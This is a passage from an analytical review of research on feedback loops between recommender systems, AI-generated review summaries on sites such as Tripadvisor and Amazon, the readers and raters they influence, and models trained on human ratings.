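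Two older experiments found that recommendations had opposite effects. Aridor and colleagues cite a field experiment on Spotify by Holtz and colleagues as evidence that personalised recommendations spread consumption across more products, while Barlacchi and colleagues cite it as evidence that recommendations narrow what people listen to. Both can be right if listeners each settle into a few favourite subjects that differ from person to person, because each individual's listening then narrows while the total spreads out. Lee and Hosanagar found the reverse at an online retailer, where recommendations broadened each customer's purchases but concentrated sales overall. Most of the algorithms that Barlacchi and colleagues tested in their 2025 Amazon simulations produced the same pattern. For example, if ten customers who each buy a different product all add the same coffee, every basket becomes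 more varied and half of all sales are coffee.

| | Each person's choices | Everyone's choices together |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix experiment, 2025 | More different titles | Less concentrated |
| Spotify experiment | Narrower | More spread out |
| Online retail experiment | Broader | More concentrated |
| Amazon simulation, 2025 | More evenly spread | More concentrated under most algorithms |

None of these experiments tested whether users' reactions changed the recommender, but an experiment on a Chinese short-video platform offers some evidence that they can. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a week-long video campaign in 2022 in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform gave these videos a small boost in the rankings for a randomly chosen tenth of its users, and ended the boost for each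 user once one of the videos had appeared. In this group, late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent, and use remained higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos for them to discover that they liked them, and that once the campaign showed these users one, their response led the recommender to show them more. If so, the campaign started a feedback loop that corrected the recommender's exposure bias. Because the platform assigned users at random, the boost very probably caused the extra use. The explanation is less certain, since the researchers inferred the change in the algorithm from what it later recommended, and some viewers may have looked for more of the celebrities' videos on their own.

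Records of ordinary use are harder to interpret than experiments. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of MovieLens in which the films that people were offered and chose became less varied over time. They ask whether people's interests might narrow on their own. They also cite research on Facebook in which users' own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did, and several studies of online news that found little evidence of a problem.

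### Why simulations and platforms disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how simulated people behave. Those in Mansoury and colleagues' study never rejected a whole list for lack of anything appealing. Real viewers can search for something else or turn the television off, so a recommender that bores them loses plays. They also hear about films from friends and newspapers. Recommendations account for about 80 per cent of Netflix viewing, but the other fifth comes from elsewhere. New titles also keep arriving, and in Jiang and colleagues' simulations a growing stock helped keep interests from becoming extreme.

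Experiments can miss effects too. Sixty days is short compared with the two years that Barlacchi and colleagues simulated. Netflix also runs tests like this on a small fraction of its members, who hardly affect the overall popularity figures from which a recommender learns. The test could therefore miss a change that would appear if everybody's viewing shifted at once.

The answer also depends on how researchers measure variety. Barlacchi and colleagues use the Gini coefficient, calculated only over the products a person has bought. It is 0 when she buys them all equally often and approaches 1 when nearly all her purchases are of one product. Someone who buys coffee five times and tea five times scores 0, the most varied result possible. If she also tries ten other products once each, her score rises to 0.33, which counts as less variety, even though the number of different products she buys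 has risen from 2 to 12.

At the end of the simulations in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, users who followed recommendations more often generally had more varied purchases or listening than those who followed them less. Yet variety fell from month to month at every adoption rate, so Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent broadening is an illusion and that the loop gradually narrows what people consume. But variety also fell when nobody followed any recommendations, so the recommender can't be the only cause. The simulated users' habit of returning to past favourites may account for much of the decline. A platform that saw its users' choices narrow over a year would likewise need a comparison group to find out whether its recommender was responsible.

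### From choosing items to writing them

Several of these findings should apply to models that write text. Exposure bias can keep a style of summary out of favour, because readers can't rate it more highly once the site stops displaying it. Repeated retraining can do harm that a single round does not. If most raters share one taste, people with other tastes may be worse off even while average ratings rise. Random exploration and statistical corrections for exposure, which engineers developed for recommenders, may also help with text.

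Personalisation carries over less well to summaries. Netflix can serve minority tastes by showing different films to different people, which is probably one reason viewing there has not narrowed to a few hits. A hotel summary is normally the same for every reader, so if 60 per cent prefer an agreeable one, the other 40 per cent get it too. A chatbot that adapts its answers to each user is closer to Netflix.

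A recommender also chooses among items that other people made. A film that goes unrecommended for a year is still in the catalogue, and a better algorithm can recommend it again. But training can make a language model less likely to write in a plain style, and the developers may need an earlier copy of the model or fresh text to recover that style. Generating more summaries differs from adding new films, because the summaries all come from the model that the ratings have already changed.

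The largest difference between recommendations and summaries is that a film recommendation is neither true nor false. Research on recommenders measures variety, popularity and time spent, so it offers evidence about homogenisation but very little about accuracy. A loss of variety is also not always a fault in summaries. If twenty guests at a hotel fall ill, every summary should mention it, but summaries that all did would score as less varied than a set in which half left it out.

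## Experiments on people: how a displayed summary changes a judgement

A slanted summary can perpetuate itself by changing how its readers rate. The first experiments on this kind of influence used numbers, because websites displayed predicted ratings and vote counts long before they displayed model-written text.

### Displayed ratings and votes

In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley and colleagues (2003) asked users of a film recommender to re-rate films, this time with a predicted rating on the screen. The new ratings moved toward the prediction whether or not it was accurate. But users could tell something was wrong when the researchers manipulated the predictions. Konstan, one of the researchers, suggested in innovations-report's *Good ratings gone bad* that a site could sway its users this way in the short term but might lose their trust.

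Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that a displayed recommendation can distort the rating a person gives, even after they have used the item. They note that this contaminates the data the recommender uses for its next predictions.

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) studied what happens when each person's choice is visible to the next. In two experiments, 14,341 people visited a website with 48 unknown songs, which they could play, rate and download. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers assigned the others at random to eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started at zero.

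In all eight worlds, downloads were more concentrated on a few hits than among people who saw no counts, but the hits differed from world to world. The songs that did best without counts rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In the first experiment, the site arranged the songs at random. In the second, it listed them by popularity, and success became more unequal and harder to predict.

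Within each world, people seemed to agree about which songs were good, and an observer who saw only one world could easily have mistaken this agreement for a sign of quality. The owner of a summary site also sees only one world. Downloads differ from ratings, though, since someone may download a popular song just out of curiosity. A follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), displayed false download counts. This weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

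Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested whether a single vote could have a lasting effect. Over five months, they randomly gave 4,049 of 101,281 comments on a news-sharing site an upvote and 1,942 a downvote, and left the rest alone. The next person to see a comment with a planted upvote was 32 per cent more likely to upvote it (for example, 66 viewers in a thousand instead of 50). The effect accumulated, and the final scores of these comments were 25 per cent higher on average.

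Planted downvotes attracted some further downvotes, but they also led other users to add upvotes, and the two reactions roughly cancelled out. Duncan Watts, who had worked on the music experiments, told MIT News that this asymmetry between upvotes and downvotes would be easier to explain if the site's users were generally positive anyway. Planted upvotes had an effect in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or a category called "fun".

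At least part of the effect of a planted upvote was a change of opinion. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013), a blog post, reports that the team found little evidence that the upvote had simply brought in more generous voters. The planted votes did draw attention to comments, but users of the same type also gave a larger share of upvotes.

If summaries influence readers the way votes do, overly positive errors are the main concern, because readers are less likely to counter them. Quan and Shen found that Tripadvisor's summaries err in this direction. But summaries may affect readers differently from votes, because they give reasons as well as a verdict and usually appear next to the reviews they describe.

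### Summaries of product reviews

On Amazon, a model-written paragraph that begins "Customers say" sums up a product's reviews. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of these paragraphs in a preregistered experiment, meaning that they recorded their plan before collecting the data. The 278 participants imagined that a friend had asked them to buy a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. For each product, they first saw the title, picture and description, then either the summary or four customer reviews, and then whichever of those two they had not yet seen. After each of these three steps, they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales.

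The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see either the summary or the reviews first, and kept that order for all four products. Each participant saw every combination of positive and negative summaries and reviews. To make two versions of a summary, the researchers kept Amazon's sentences and reversed the judgements, so that the camera's "fast" autofocus became "slow". They took the positive reviews from those with four or five stars and the negative ones from those with one or two, and left out the star ratings.

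On average, a summary moved participants' attitudes 0.64 points in its own direction. The average conceals large differences. The regression that Wang and colleagues fitted implies these changes for a person whose previous rating was average:

| Change in attitude (five-point scale) | Positive summary | Negative summary |
|---|---|---|
| Summary shown before the reviews | +0.3 | −1.5 |
| Summary shown after the reviews | +0.2 | −0.6 |

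Negative summaries had much more influence than positive ones, which seems to contradict the experiment with planted votes. The rating scale may partly explain this. If someone has already given a camera four out of five after reading the seller's description, a positive summary can raise the rating by only one point, but a negative summary can lower it by three. The regression adjusts for the previous rating, but it makes the same adjustment for positive and negative summaries, so it can't remove this effect.

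Summaries had much less effect on participants' judgement when they came second than when they came first, while reviews had nearly the same effect in either position. Wang and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first information one receives. Whichever source came first anchored participants' judgement, but only the reviews could displace an existing anchor.

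The results did not support the researchers' prediction that summaries would influence people more than reviews. When the summary and the reviews agreed, the difference between their effects was small enough to be due to chance. When they conflicted, the reviews moved attitudes about 0.7 points further than the summary did. People who read a summary and then several reviews will therefore tend to end up closer to the reviews. The summary influences people most when they stop reading after it, but the experiment did not test this because it showed everyone both.

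Participants seem to have underestimated the summaries' influence. Asked to rank the three sources by helpfulness, they usually put the reviews first and the summary about level with the seller's description. In about 28 per cent of cases, they ranked the reviews above the summary even though the summary had changed their rating more. The reverse happened in only about 5 per cent. Wang and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, and helpfulness is slightly different from influence, since a person can find the reviews more helpful while knowing that the summary changed her mind. But the result is a reason for caution with "was this summary helpful?" buttons, because a summary that few readers call helpful may still affect what they think of the product.

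The reversed summaries were also more extreme than Amazon's usual ones, and participants spent no money. Most importantly for the loop, they gave their opinions before using the product. A buyer who has used the leash for a month has better evidence than any summary, although research that Adomavicius and colleagues describe suggests that experience does not always erase the influence of what people saw beforehand.

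### Search results and discussions

Summaries also affect opinions on subjects that people can't easily check for themselves. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on four debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary. The others had a summary that stressed either benefits or harms, at the top or in the middle of the page.

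Summaries about benefits and summaries about harms each shifted attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a summary about benefits was more favourable than about 60 per cent of those who saw none. Summaries about harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while summaries about benefits had no clear effect on either.

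Placement mattered less than it did in the Amazon experiment. Moving the summary from the middle to the top of the page slightly strengthened its effect on attitudes but had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support. This may be because readers can still easily notice a summary in the middle and read it first, whereas Wang and colleagues controlled what participants saw before each summary.

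Xu and colleagues did not compare the summaries with the same text presented as a person's work, so the effect may have come just from reading another argument for one side. This matters for judging whether people trust AI too much, but less for the feedback loop, because the summary changes ratings either way.

The effect of a summary can also depend on what it reports about other people's opinions. In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) had 144 people read simulated social media discussions with two kinds of AI summary. Summaries that gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed made participants conform to the majority more than reading the comments alone did. Prose summaries of the discussion made polarised threads seem more balanced than they were, so participants changed their opinions less.

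Hotel summaries could mislead in the second way. Readers of "Some guests enjoyed the food, while others had concerns" may imagine that roughly half the guests complained, even if nine in ten did. Adding percentages would correct this impression, but the results of Govers and colleagues suggest it would also encourage later guests to agree with the majority.

These experiments measured opinions, but a summary of reviews draws on what people write. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which people could join simulated discussions. Participants who saw AI summaries wrote comments that were more similar to the summaries and of higher quality, but they engaged less with the threads. Cheng and colleagues reported a similar convergence after Tripadvisor introduced summaries, but random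 assignment in the discussion experiments makes it much clearer that the summaries were the cause.

### Raters who see a model's answer

Developers often pay people to label text, then use the labels to train or test a model. To save time, they may have a model suggest labels for people to check. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this practice with 410 annotators, who made more than 7,000 annotations. The main task was to identify themes, such as vaccine hesitancy, in 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

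Some annotators saw no suggestions. Others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text that identified AI as the source, or as highlighted answers on the form. The suggestions strongly influenced the annotators and significantly changed the overall distribution of labels. Annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with them, though some of the extra time probably went on a question about how good the suggestions were. Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they did no better or worse on questions that tested their understanding.

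Schroeder and colleagues then used the labels to grade language models. The models scored significantly higher against labels from people who had seen suggestions than against those from people who had worked alone. A developer could easily mistake the higher score for evidence of a better model, when the model's suggestions had only influenced the labels used to grade it.

The suggested labels may not have been worse, however. People working alone often disagreed about these themes, and GPT-4 may have pointed out some they had missed. The experiment had no independent standard for judging which labels were better.

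*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments on a total of 1,401 people that used a task with a known correct answer. In the first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it classified 65 per cent of new groups as more sad.

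The network exaggerated the bias because the participants' answers were noisy. Suppose labels are completely random except that 53 per cent of them are "sad". The best guess for any picture is "sad", which will match the label 53 per cent of the time. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on labels like these, it answered "sad" every time. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same small bias, its answers had a bias of 3 percentage points, no more than the labels themselves. The participants' answers were 63 per cent accurate, and the network trained on them fell between these extremes.

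A new group of people then worked with the biased network. For each set of faces, they answered first, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They switched in about a third of the cases where the two answers differed. Their first answers also shifted, from 50 per cent "sad" before the interaction to 61 per cent by the final block of trials. Collecting each rating before showing the model's answer did not prevent this, because the bias carried over from earlier trials.

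Participants' bias did not grow when they saw other people's answers instead of the network's. When the researchers told participants that the network's answers came from a person, the bias still grew, but less. Glickman and Sharot conclude that both the quality of the network's answers and people's beliefs about AI contributed to the increase. The network's answers were more consistent than a person's, which made their pattern easier to learn. Accurate AI systems improved people's judgements, so the same process can also correct errors.

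The first raters had a bias of 3 percentage points, the network trained on their answers had a bias of 15, and the people who worked with the network ended with a bias of 11. If a second network were trained on those people's answers, its training data would be nearly four times as biased as the first network's. This is an extrapolation, because Glickman and Sharot trained the network only once, on answers from people who had never seen it. Flashed faces are also unusually hard to judge, whereas a hotel guest has several days to form an opinion.

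### Raters' standards over time

Most of these experiments last a single session, so they can't show whether people's standards change over weeks or months. They also do not retrain a model on the ratings it influenced. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, came closer to a complete cycle. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate ideas for research projects in two waves, typically about three weeks apart. In each wave, every researcher rated six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea, which was the same both times.

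Between the waves, Zhang and colleagues adjusted a model that scored ideas so that its scores matched the first ratings more closely. The adjusted model then chose the AI-generated ideas for the second wave. These ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set on a ten-point scale, but the human-written idea, which was the same in both waves, also scored 0.44 points higher. After the team subtracted each person's change on that idea, no improvement remained.

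Despite the paper's title, the evidence for a general change in standards is weak. The 0.44-point rise could easily be due to chance, since its 95 per cent confidence interval (−0.12 to 1.01) includes zero. The evidence that individuals are inconsistent is clearer. On a reliability scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the researchers' two ratings of the same idea scored 0.59. One person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that their opinion had really changed. By contrast, the importance people gave to qualities such as clarity and originality stayed about the same.

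This inconsistency also makes it hard to say whether the adjustment worked. The correction relies on one repeated idea per person, and the corrected result could be anything from a loss of 0.77 points to a gain of 0.45. There may therefore have been a real improvement as large as the one that seemed to disappear. The study does show how a team with no unchanged item to compare could mistake more generous raters for a better model.

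Zhang and colleagues also could not tell why ratings changed. Participants may have become familiar with the questions, read new papers in their field or adjusted their expectations after seeing the AI-generated ideas. Everyone rated AI-generated ideas in both waves, so the study had no comparison group to separate the last explanation from the others.

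## Natural experiments: AI summaries of customer reviews

In November 2023, Tripadvisor began showing AI summaries above the reviews of some of its hotels. Expedia, a travel site that lists many of the same hotels, did not. Economists call an event like this a natural experiment because it changes conditions for only some people, without a researcher arranging it. Outsiders can observe the summary, the ratings that guests give afterwards, and the pool of reviews used for the next summary.

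### The same hotels on two sites

Cheng and colleagues studied 619 hotels in Texas, California and New York that had received summaries. They collected each hotel's reviews on Tripadvisor and Expedia from three months before the launch to three months after, and compared them using difference-in-differences. Suppose a hotel got 50 reviews a month on each site before the launch, then 36 on Tripadvisor and 45 on Expedia. The researchers would infer from Expedia that winter would have reduced Tripadvisor's reviews to 45 anyway, and would attribute only the further fall from 45 to 36, or 20 per cent, to the summaries.

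Each hotel is compared with itself across two sites, so it matters much less that Tripadvisor chose which hotels got a summary. If a hotel hires a better manager, for example, its reviews should improve on both sites.

Compared with Expedia, the number of reviews on Tripadvisor fell by about 18 per cent, the average rating rose by 0.056 stars, and the average review became about 4 per cent shorter. The fall in the number of reviews is by far the firmest result, at eight times its standard error. The rise in ratings is a little over twice its standard error. The fall in length is slightly under twice its standard error and misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

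Cheng and colleagues think that some people did not write a review because they saw that the summary already covered their opinion. In support, they found that the number of reviews fell by about 21 per cent where the summary was easy to read and 14 per cent where it was harder.

Their figures suggest that strongly negative reviews were probably a minority of those lost, although they conclude that the lost reviews were mainly of this kind. The share of strongly negative reviews fell by 1.2 percentage points. If a hotel used to get 100 reviews, 15 of them strongly negative, it would now get 82, of which 13.8 per cent, or about 11, would be strongly negative. About four of the 18 missing reviews would therefore be complaints. Complaints did decline faster than praise, especially at hotels with fewer than four stars.

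This small drop in strongly negative reviews could explain most of the rise in ratings. If strongly negative reviews average 1.5 stars and all others 4.5, a fall of 1.2 percentage points in the negative share raises the average by 0.036 stars, about two-thirds of the observed increase. So the guests who still wrote reviews may have been hardly more generous than before. Whether an unhappy guest softens a complaint or never posts it makes little difference to the next summary, because the complaint is missing from the pool either way.

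Later reviews also resembled the summaries more in topic, tone, length and reading level, but the changes were tiny. Reviews moved closer to their summaries by about 12 characters, or two words, in length and by about an eighth of a school year in reading level. Cheng and colleagues attribute the imitation mainly to inexperienced reviewers, yet the estimated change in topic was almost the same for experienced reviewers.

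Some of the resemblance may have arisen because the summaries drew partly on the later reviews, rather than because reviewers imitated the summaries. This would have happened if Tripadvisor was already updating its summaries every month in 2023, as it told Which? it does now, and the researchers used summaries from the end of their study period.

### What could mislead the comparison

Difference-in-differences assumes that without the summaries, reviews on the two sites would have changed in parallel. Cheng and colleagues found no sign that the sites were diverging before the launch, although they had only three earlier months to check.

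A change that affected the whole of one site would be a serious problem. If Tripadvisor had also redesigned its review form that November, or sent fewer emails asking guests for reviews, the change would have affected all 619 hotels at once, and its effect would have been attributed to the summaries. Studying more hotels would not help, because the comparison would still involve only two sites.

How Tripadvisor chose hotels for summaries could also matter. Every summary in the sample drew on at least 20 reviews. If Tripadvisor picked hotels that had recently received unusually many reviews, the number of new reviews would probably have fallen back to normal even without the summaries, and only on Tripadvisor.

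Travellers also move between the sites. Someone may read a summary on Tripadvisor, then book through Expedia and post a review there. If the summary affects that review as it would have on Tripadvisor, the comparison will understate the summary's effect. But if unhappy guests posted their complaints on Expedia instead of Tripadvisor, the comparison would overstate the effect, because each complaint would widen the gap both by being missing from Tripadvisor and by appearing on Expedia.

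### Missing complaints or happier guests

The same researchers later interpreted the launch much more favourably. In *"Word-of-AI" and Matching Quality*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2025) again compared hotels on the two sites and found that ratings became higher and less spread out. They argue that summaries help travellers find hotels that suit them. For example, a light sleeper who reads about street noise books somewhere else, sleeps better and has no reason to write an angry review. If so, complaints fell and ratings rose because travellers had fewer bad stays, not because of drift.

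As evidence, they report that the benefit was larger at hotels whose quality was more uncertain, and that guests had better experiences with rooms, value, noise and service. They also report that guests did not imitate the summaries, which contradicts their first paper.

Much of the evidence fits both interpretations. In the first paper, readable summaries reduced the number of reviews more, and in the second they improved ratings more. A readable summary can help someone choose a hotel, but it can also leave a guest with the impression that there is nothing to add. Reviews also became more assertive, perhaps because guests got what they expected or because they picked up the summary's confident tone.

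Better matching doesn't easily explain the fall in the number of reviews. A well-matched guest can still write a review, so better matching should replace complaints with praise and leave the total roughly unchanged. People also often book hotels weeks or months ahead, so many who wrote reviews soon after the launch must have chosen their hotel before it had a summary. And a summary can match people to hotels only if it contains the relevant facts. The summary of the Riu Palace Santa Maria, for example, used the word "spotless", which would not have helped anyone worried about hygiene.

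A site could separate the two interpretations by randomly showing or hiding the summary both when a traveller chooses a hotel and when the same traveller returns to write a review. The summary can improve matching only if travellers see it before they choose, and any direct influence on the writing should be strongest when they see it as they write the review. Without an experiment, researchers could check whether ratings rose just as much among guests who had booked before the launch, in which case matching could not be the reason.

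The site could check whether unhappy guests had merely stopped posting reviews by asking a random sample of all guests, including those who never post, for a private rating. Refund requests and repeat bookings would also help, since a guest who asks for a refund was probably unhappy, regardless of the public reviews.

### Different results on other sites

On Amazon, summaries seem to have had the opposite effect, increasing the number of later reviews. Sun and Tong (2026), in *Amplifying or Muting?*, studied women's sweaters, matching products with similar characteristics before applying difference-in-differences. They found no significant effect on ratings, though this does not rule out one as small as the effect on Tripadvisor. When the available information about a sweater was more controversial, the summary had a more positive effect on the number of reviews and a more negative effect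 on ratings. Reading about a disagreement in the summary may prompt buyers to join in, which would add more criticism to the pool.

The number of reviews depends on how many people buy a product and what share of them write reviews. If a summary increases sales by 30 per cent and reduces the share of buyers who write reviews by 10 per cent, the number of reviews will still rise by 17 per cent. A clothing seller can usually supply more sweaters, but a full hotel can't add rooms. This difference could explain why reviews rose in one study and fell in the other, although neither study tested it.

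In the field experiment on Trip.com by Wang and colleagues, summaries increased purchases, which supports the first part of this explanation. The summaries also drew users away from detailed reviews. In the experiment with cameras and dog leashes by Wang and colleagues, detailed reviews outweighed a summary that contradicted them.

Researchers also disagree about whether people copy summaries. *AI Summaries and Online Review Contributions* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewers on two Chinese travel sites tried to differ from the summaries. After one site introduced summaries of review text, a larger share of new reviews included photographs, and text-only reviews contained more new information. When summaries covered photographs as well, reviewers shifted back towards text alone, and the photographs they posted were more original. If this behaviour is common, summaries could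 prompt reviewers to add the details that the summaries left out, and the shared pool would become more varied. But a review can contain a new detail and still adopt the summary's cheerful tone, so these results do not directly contradict the first Tripadvisor paper.

Software can also steer reviews as people write them. *AI in the Pen* (Wang, Liang and Wei, 2025) studied a tool that Yelp introduced in April 2023, which reminds restaurant reviewers to cover food, service and ambiance and ticks off each topic as they mention it. The study compared 2023 with 2022 in seven American cities, using about 1.56 million reviews. With the tool, reviews were about 4.8 per cent longer and covered the three topics more evenly, but there were about 2.5 per cent fewer of them. They also received 3.7 per cent fewer "helpful" votes, which the paper attributes to more complex text. If Yelp selected reviews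 for a summary by their helpful votes, it would tend to pass over the broader reviews that the tool encourages.

### Why summaries lean positive

Quan and Shen found an average gap in sentiment of 0.23 between Tripadvisor's summaries and the underlying reviews. The gap was about 0.2 for good hotels but reached about 0.45 for some weaker ones. They presented these results in March 2026 at a conference held by the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, and suggested that such summaries might count as deceptive.

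At the same conference, Holtz (2026) asked in *Generative AI as a market intermediary* whether the result would hold with other measures of sentiment. The question is reasonable because the program Quan and Shen used adds up scores for emotional words and compresses the total into a range from −1 to +1. A long text with mostly positive words therefore scores close to +1 even if it includes some criticism. Suppose eight of a hotel's ten reviews score 0.84 and two score −0.84, for an average of 0.50. A summary that fairly lists eight compliments and two complaints of equal strength could score about 0.95.

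This effect would be largest for hotels with mixed reviews and would disappear where all the reviews were glowing. Quan and Shen found much the same pattern: the gap peaked at hotels rated between 2.5 and 3 stars and shrank towards zero at five. Some of the gap may therefore come from the measurement. Holtz also pointed out that they had studied only one site and one summarising system.

Which? staff read the reviews rather than relying on a sentiment score. In reviews of a hotel in Turkey, several guests reported sexual harassment by male employees, but Tripadvisor's summary called the service "friendly" and said a few had noted "lapses". Which? chose striking examples, so they do not show how often summaries understate serious complaints.

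Tripadvisor told Which? that its system looks for the themes reviewers mention most often and treats reviews equally regardless of rating. A small number of reports of illness may therefore not count as a main theme, while "great location" easily does, even if the model has no bias towards positive comments. Counting mentions gives a fair picture of what guests usually write about, but it is a poor way to find rare dangers. Which? found that Google's summary of the Riu Palace did warn of "potential for illness", so positive summaries are not inevitable.

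Selecting common themes can also give extra weight to fake reviews. According to Zhai and Ching (2026), *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, Amazon's system extracts keywords that many reviews mention, estimates the sentiment of the reviews that mention them, and uses a small language model to turn the results into a paragraph. Reviews that mention none of the keywords don't affect the sentiment. People paid to praise a product they may hardly know tend to write about the same general merits, while real customers mention a wider range of things.

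In an archive of older Amazon reviews, suspected fakes were longer and more alike than genuine reviews. When Zhai and Ching ran a standard clustering program on the archive, 50 per cent of the suspected fakes fell into a common theme, compared with 42 per cent of the rest. At those rates, if 20 of a product's 100 reviews were fake, they would make up about 23 per cent of the reviews in common themes. That distortion is modest, but the suspected fakes were also more positive than even genuine five-star reviews.

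Zhai and Ching then examined Amazon's own summaries of 16,921 products. They could not identify the fake reviews directly, so they used the grades of RateBud, a website that assesses the credibility of Amazon reviews. Summaries of products with suspicious grades were about 0.09 stars more positive, relative to the average rating, than those of other products from outside sellers. RateBud's grades partly reflect the quality of the review text, so repetitive reviews may have contributed to the suspicious grades.

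A second comparison avoids this problem. Amazon very rarely buys fake reviews for products it sells itself, and its summaries of those products were less positive than its summaries of other sellers' products. The difference disappeared among products costing more than about $100. Sellers usually refund the price to people who write fake reviews, so faking reviews is expensive for costly products. This price pattern makes fake reviews a more convincing explanation than a general difference between Amazon and other sellers.

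After Amazon introduced summaries, the sales ranks of products with suspicious grades improved by about 20 per cent relative to others, while those of products sold by Amazon worsened by about 10 per cent. If buying fake reviews has become more profitable, sellers have a reason to buy more, and the next summary will draw on those reviews. Sellers would drive this loop, even if no honest customer changed a rating.

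Sites may also have a commercial reason to prefer positive summaries. Choi, Ghose and colleagues, in *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, report a randomised experiment with 152,634 users of an Asian car-sales site between November 2024 and August 2025. One group saw no summary and made 60 purchases. The other six groups, each of about 22,000 people, saw summaries that differed in content and in the label that named their source. They made the following numbers of purchases:

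| Label on the summary | Strengths and weaknesses | Strengths only |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 70 | 85 |
| "Human Editor-Generated" | 97 | 110 |
| "AI-Generated" | 38 | 87 |

Summaries that listed only strengths sold more cars under every label, but the difference was large only when the label named AI. Holtz warned that comparing so many groups can produce differences by chance, though chance is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 38 versus 87. A site that labelled its summaries as AI-generated and kept whichever version sold best would have dropped the weaknesses, so purchases would have selected the text much as ratings do elsewhere. On Trip.com, however, Wang and colleagues found that consumers preferred objective summaries.

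### From one summary to the next

Together, these findings suggest how one positive summary could make the next more positive. A summary leaves out a hotel's hygiene problems because few reviews mention them. Some guests who would have complained then post nothing, and others soften what they write, so the next summary draws on a slightly more positive set of reviews.

On Tripadvisor this would happen slowly, because each monthly update uses a full year of reviews. If the share of new reviews that were strongly negative fell by 1.2 percentage points straight after the launch, the share in the full year's reviews would have fallen by only about 0.3 points after three months. But even a small change could make a complaint disappear from the summary if it had only just counted as a theme.

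The fall in the number of reviews could itself affect later summaries. Quan and Shen found that summaries were more inflated at hotels with fewer reviews. If that is because the model has less information to work with, a summary that discourages people from writing reviews will make later summaries more positive, even if the remaining reviews are just as critical.

The eventual drift depends on how strongly each round affects the next. Suppose the first summary reduces the share of negative reviews by 1.2 points, and each later round adds a tenth of the previous round's reduction. The total reduction then approaches about 1.3 points. If each round adds half, it approaches 2.4 points. The Tripadvisor study estimated only the initial change, so it doesn't show which case is closer to the truth. Average sentiment is already 0.94 out of 1, so the summaries can't become much more positive, and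 the loss of particular warnings is probably the greater danger.

Other reactions would counteract the drift. Guests expecting a spotless room because of the summary may be angrier about a dirty one, and reviewers like those in Zhou and colleagues' study may report what the summary left out.

Cheng and colleagues measured an average sentiment of 0.87 for summaries in the first months after the launch, and Quan and Shen measured 0.94 in November 2025. Drift would produce a rise like this, but the two teams studied different hotels, and Tripadvisor may have changed its model in the meantime.

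No published study appears to have followed the same hotels or products through several rounds of summaries and reviews. A site could do this by writing monthly summaries for all its hotels but displaying them for only a randomly chosen half. The hidden summaries would be a baseline for how the text changes when nobody reads it. If the displayed summaries grew more positive than the hidden ones month after month, without a matching improvement in private guest ratings, that would be strong evidence of drift.

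## Training experiments: what models learn from being rated

Outsiders can't see whether a site like Tripadvisor or Amazon trains its summary model on readers' reactions, but researchers who train their own models can compare a model before and after it learns from ratings. Their experiments leave little doubt that this training changes the model. Whether it improves the model depends on how strongly the developers optimise for high ratings and on whether the raters can recognise a good answer.

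### Summaries trained on people's choices

One of the best-known early experiments was about summaries. People on Reddit often end a long post with their own short summary, marked "TL;DR" for "too long; didn't read". In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 123,169 such posts and trained language models to imitate the summaries, which gave them a starting model.

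They then showed paid raters a post with two summaries and asked which was better. They trained a reward model on the choices and used it to train the summariser through RLHF. The KL penalty partly served to keep the summaries similar to those the reward model had learned to judge. The team alternated between collecting comparisons and retraining on everything collected so far, and eventually published 64,832 comparisons.

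In 61 per cent of comparisons, raters preferred the summary by the model trained on ratings to the one written by a Reddit user. The figure was 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate human-written summaries. A larger model trained the same way as the first did better still, and raters gave 45 per cent of its summaries full marks, compared with 23 per cent of the human-written ones.

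Some of this gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries. Length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over a model of the same size that had only learned to imitate. After Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length, raters still preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65 per cent of the time.

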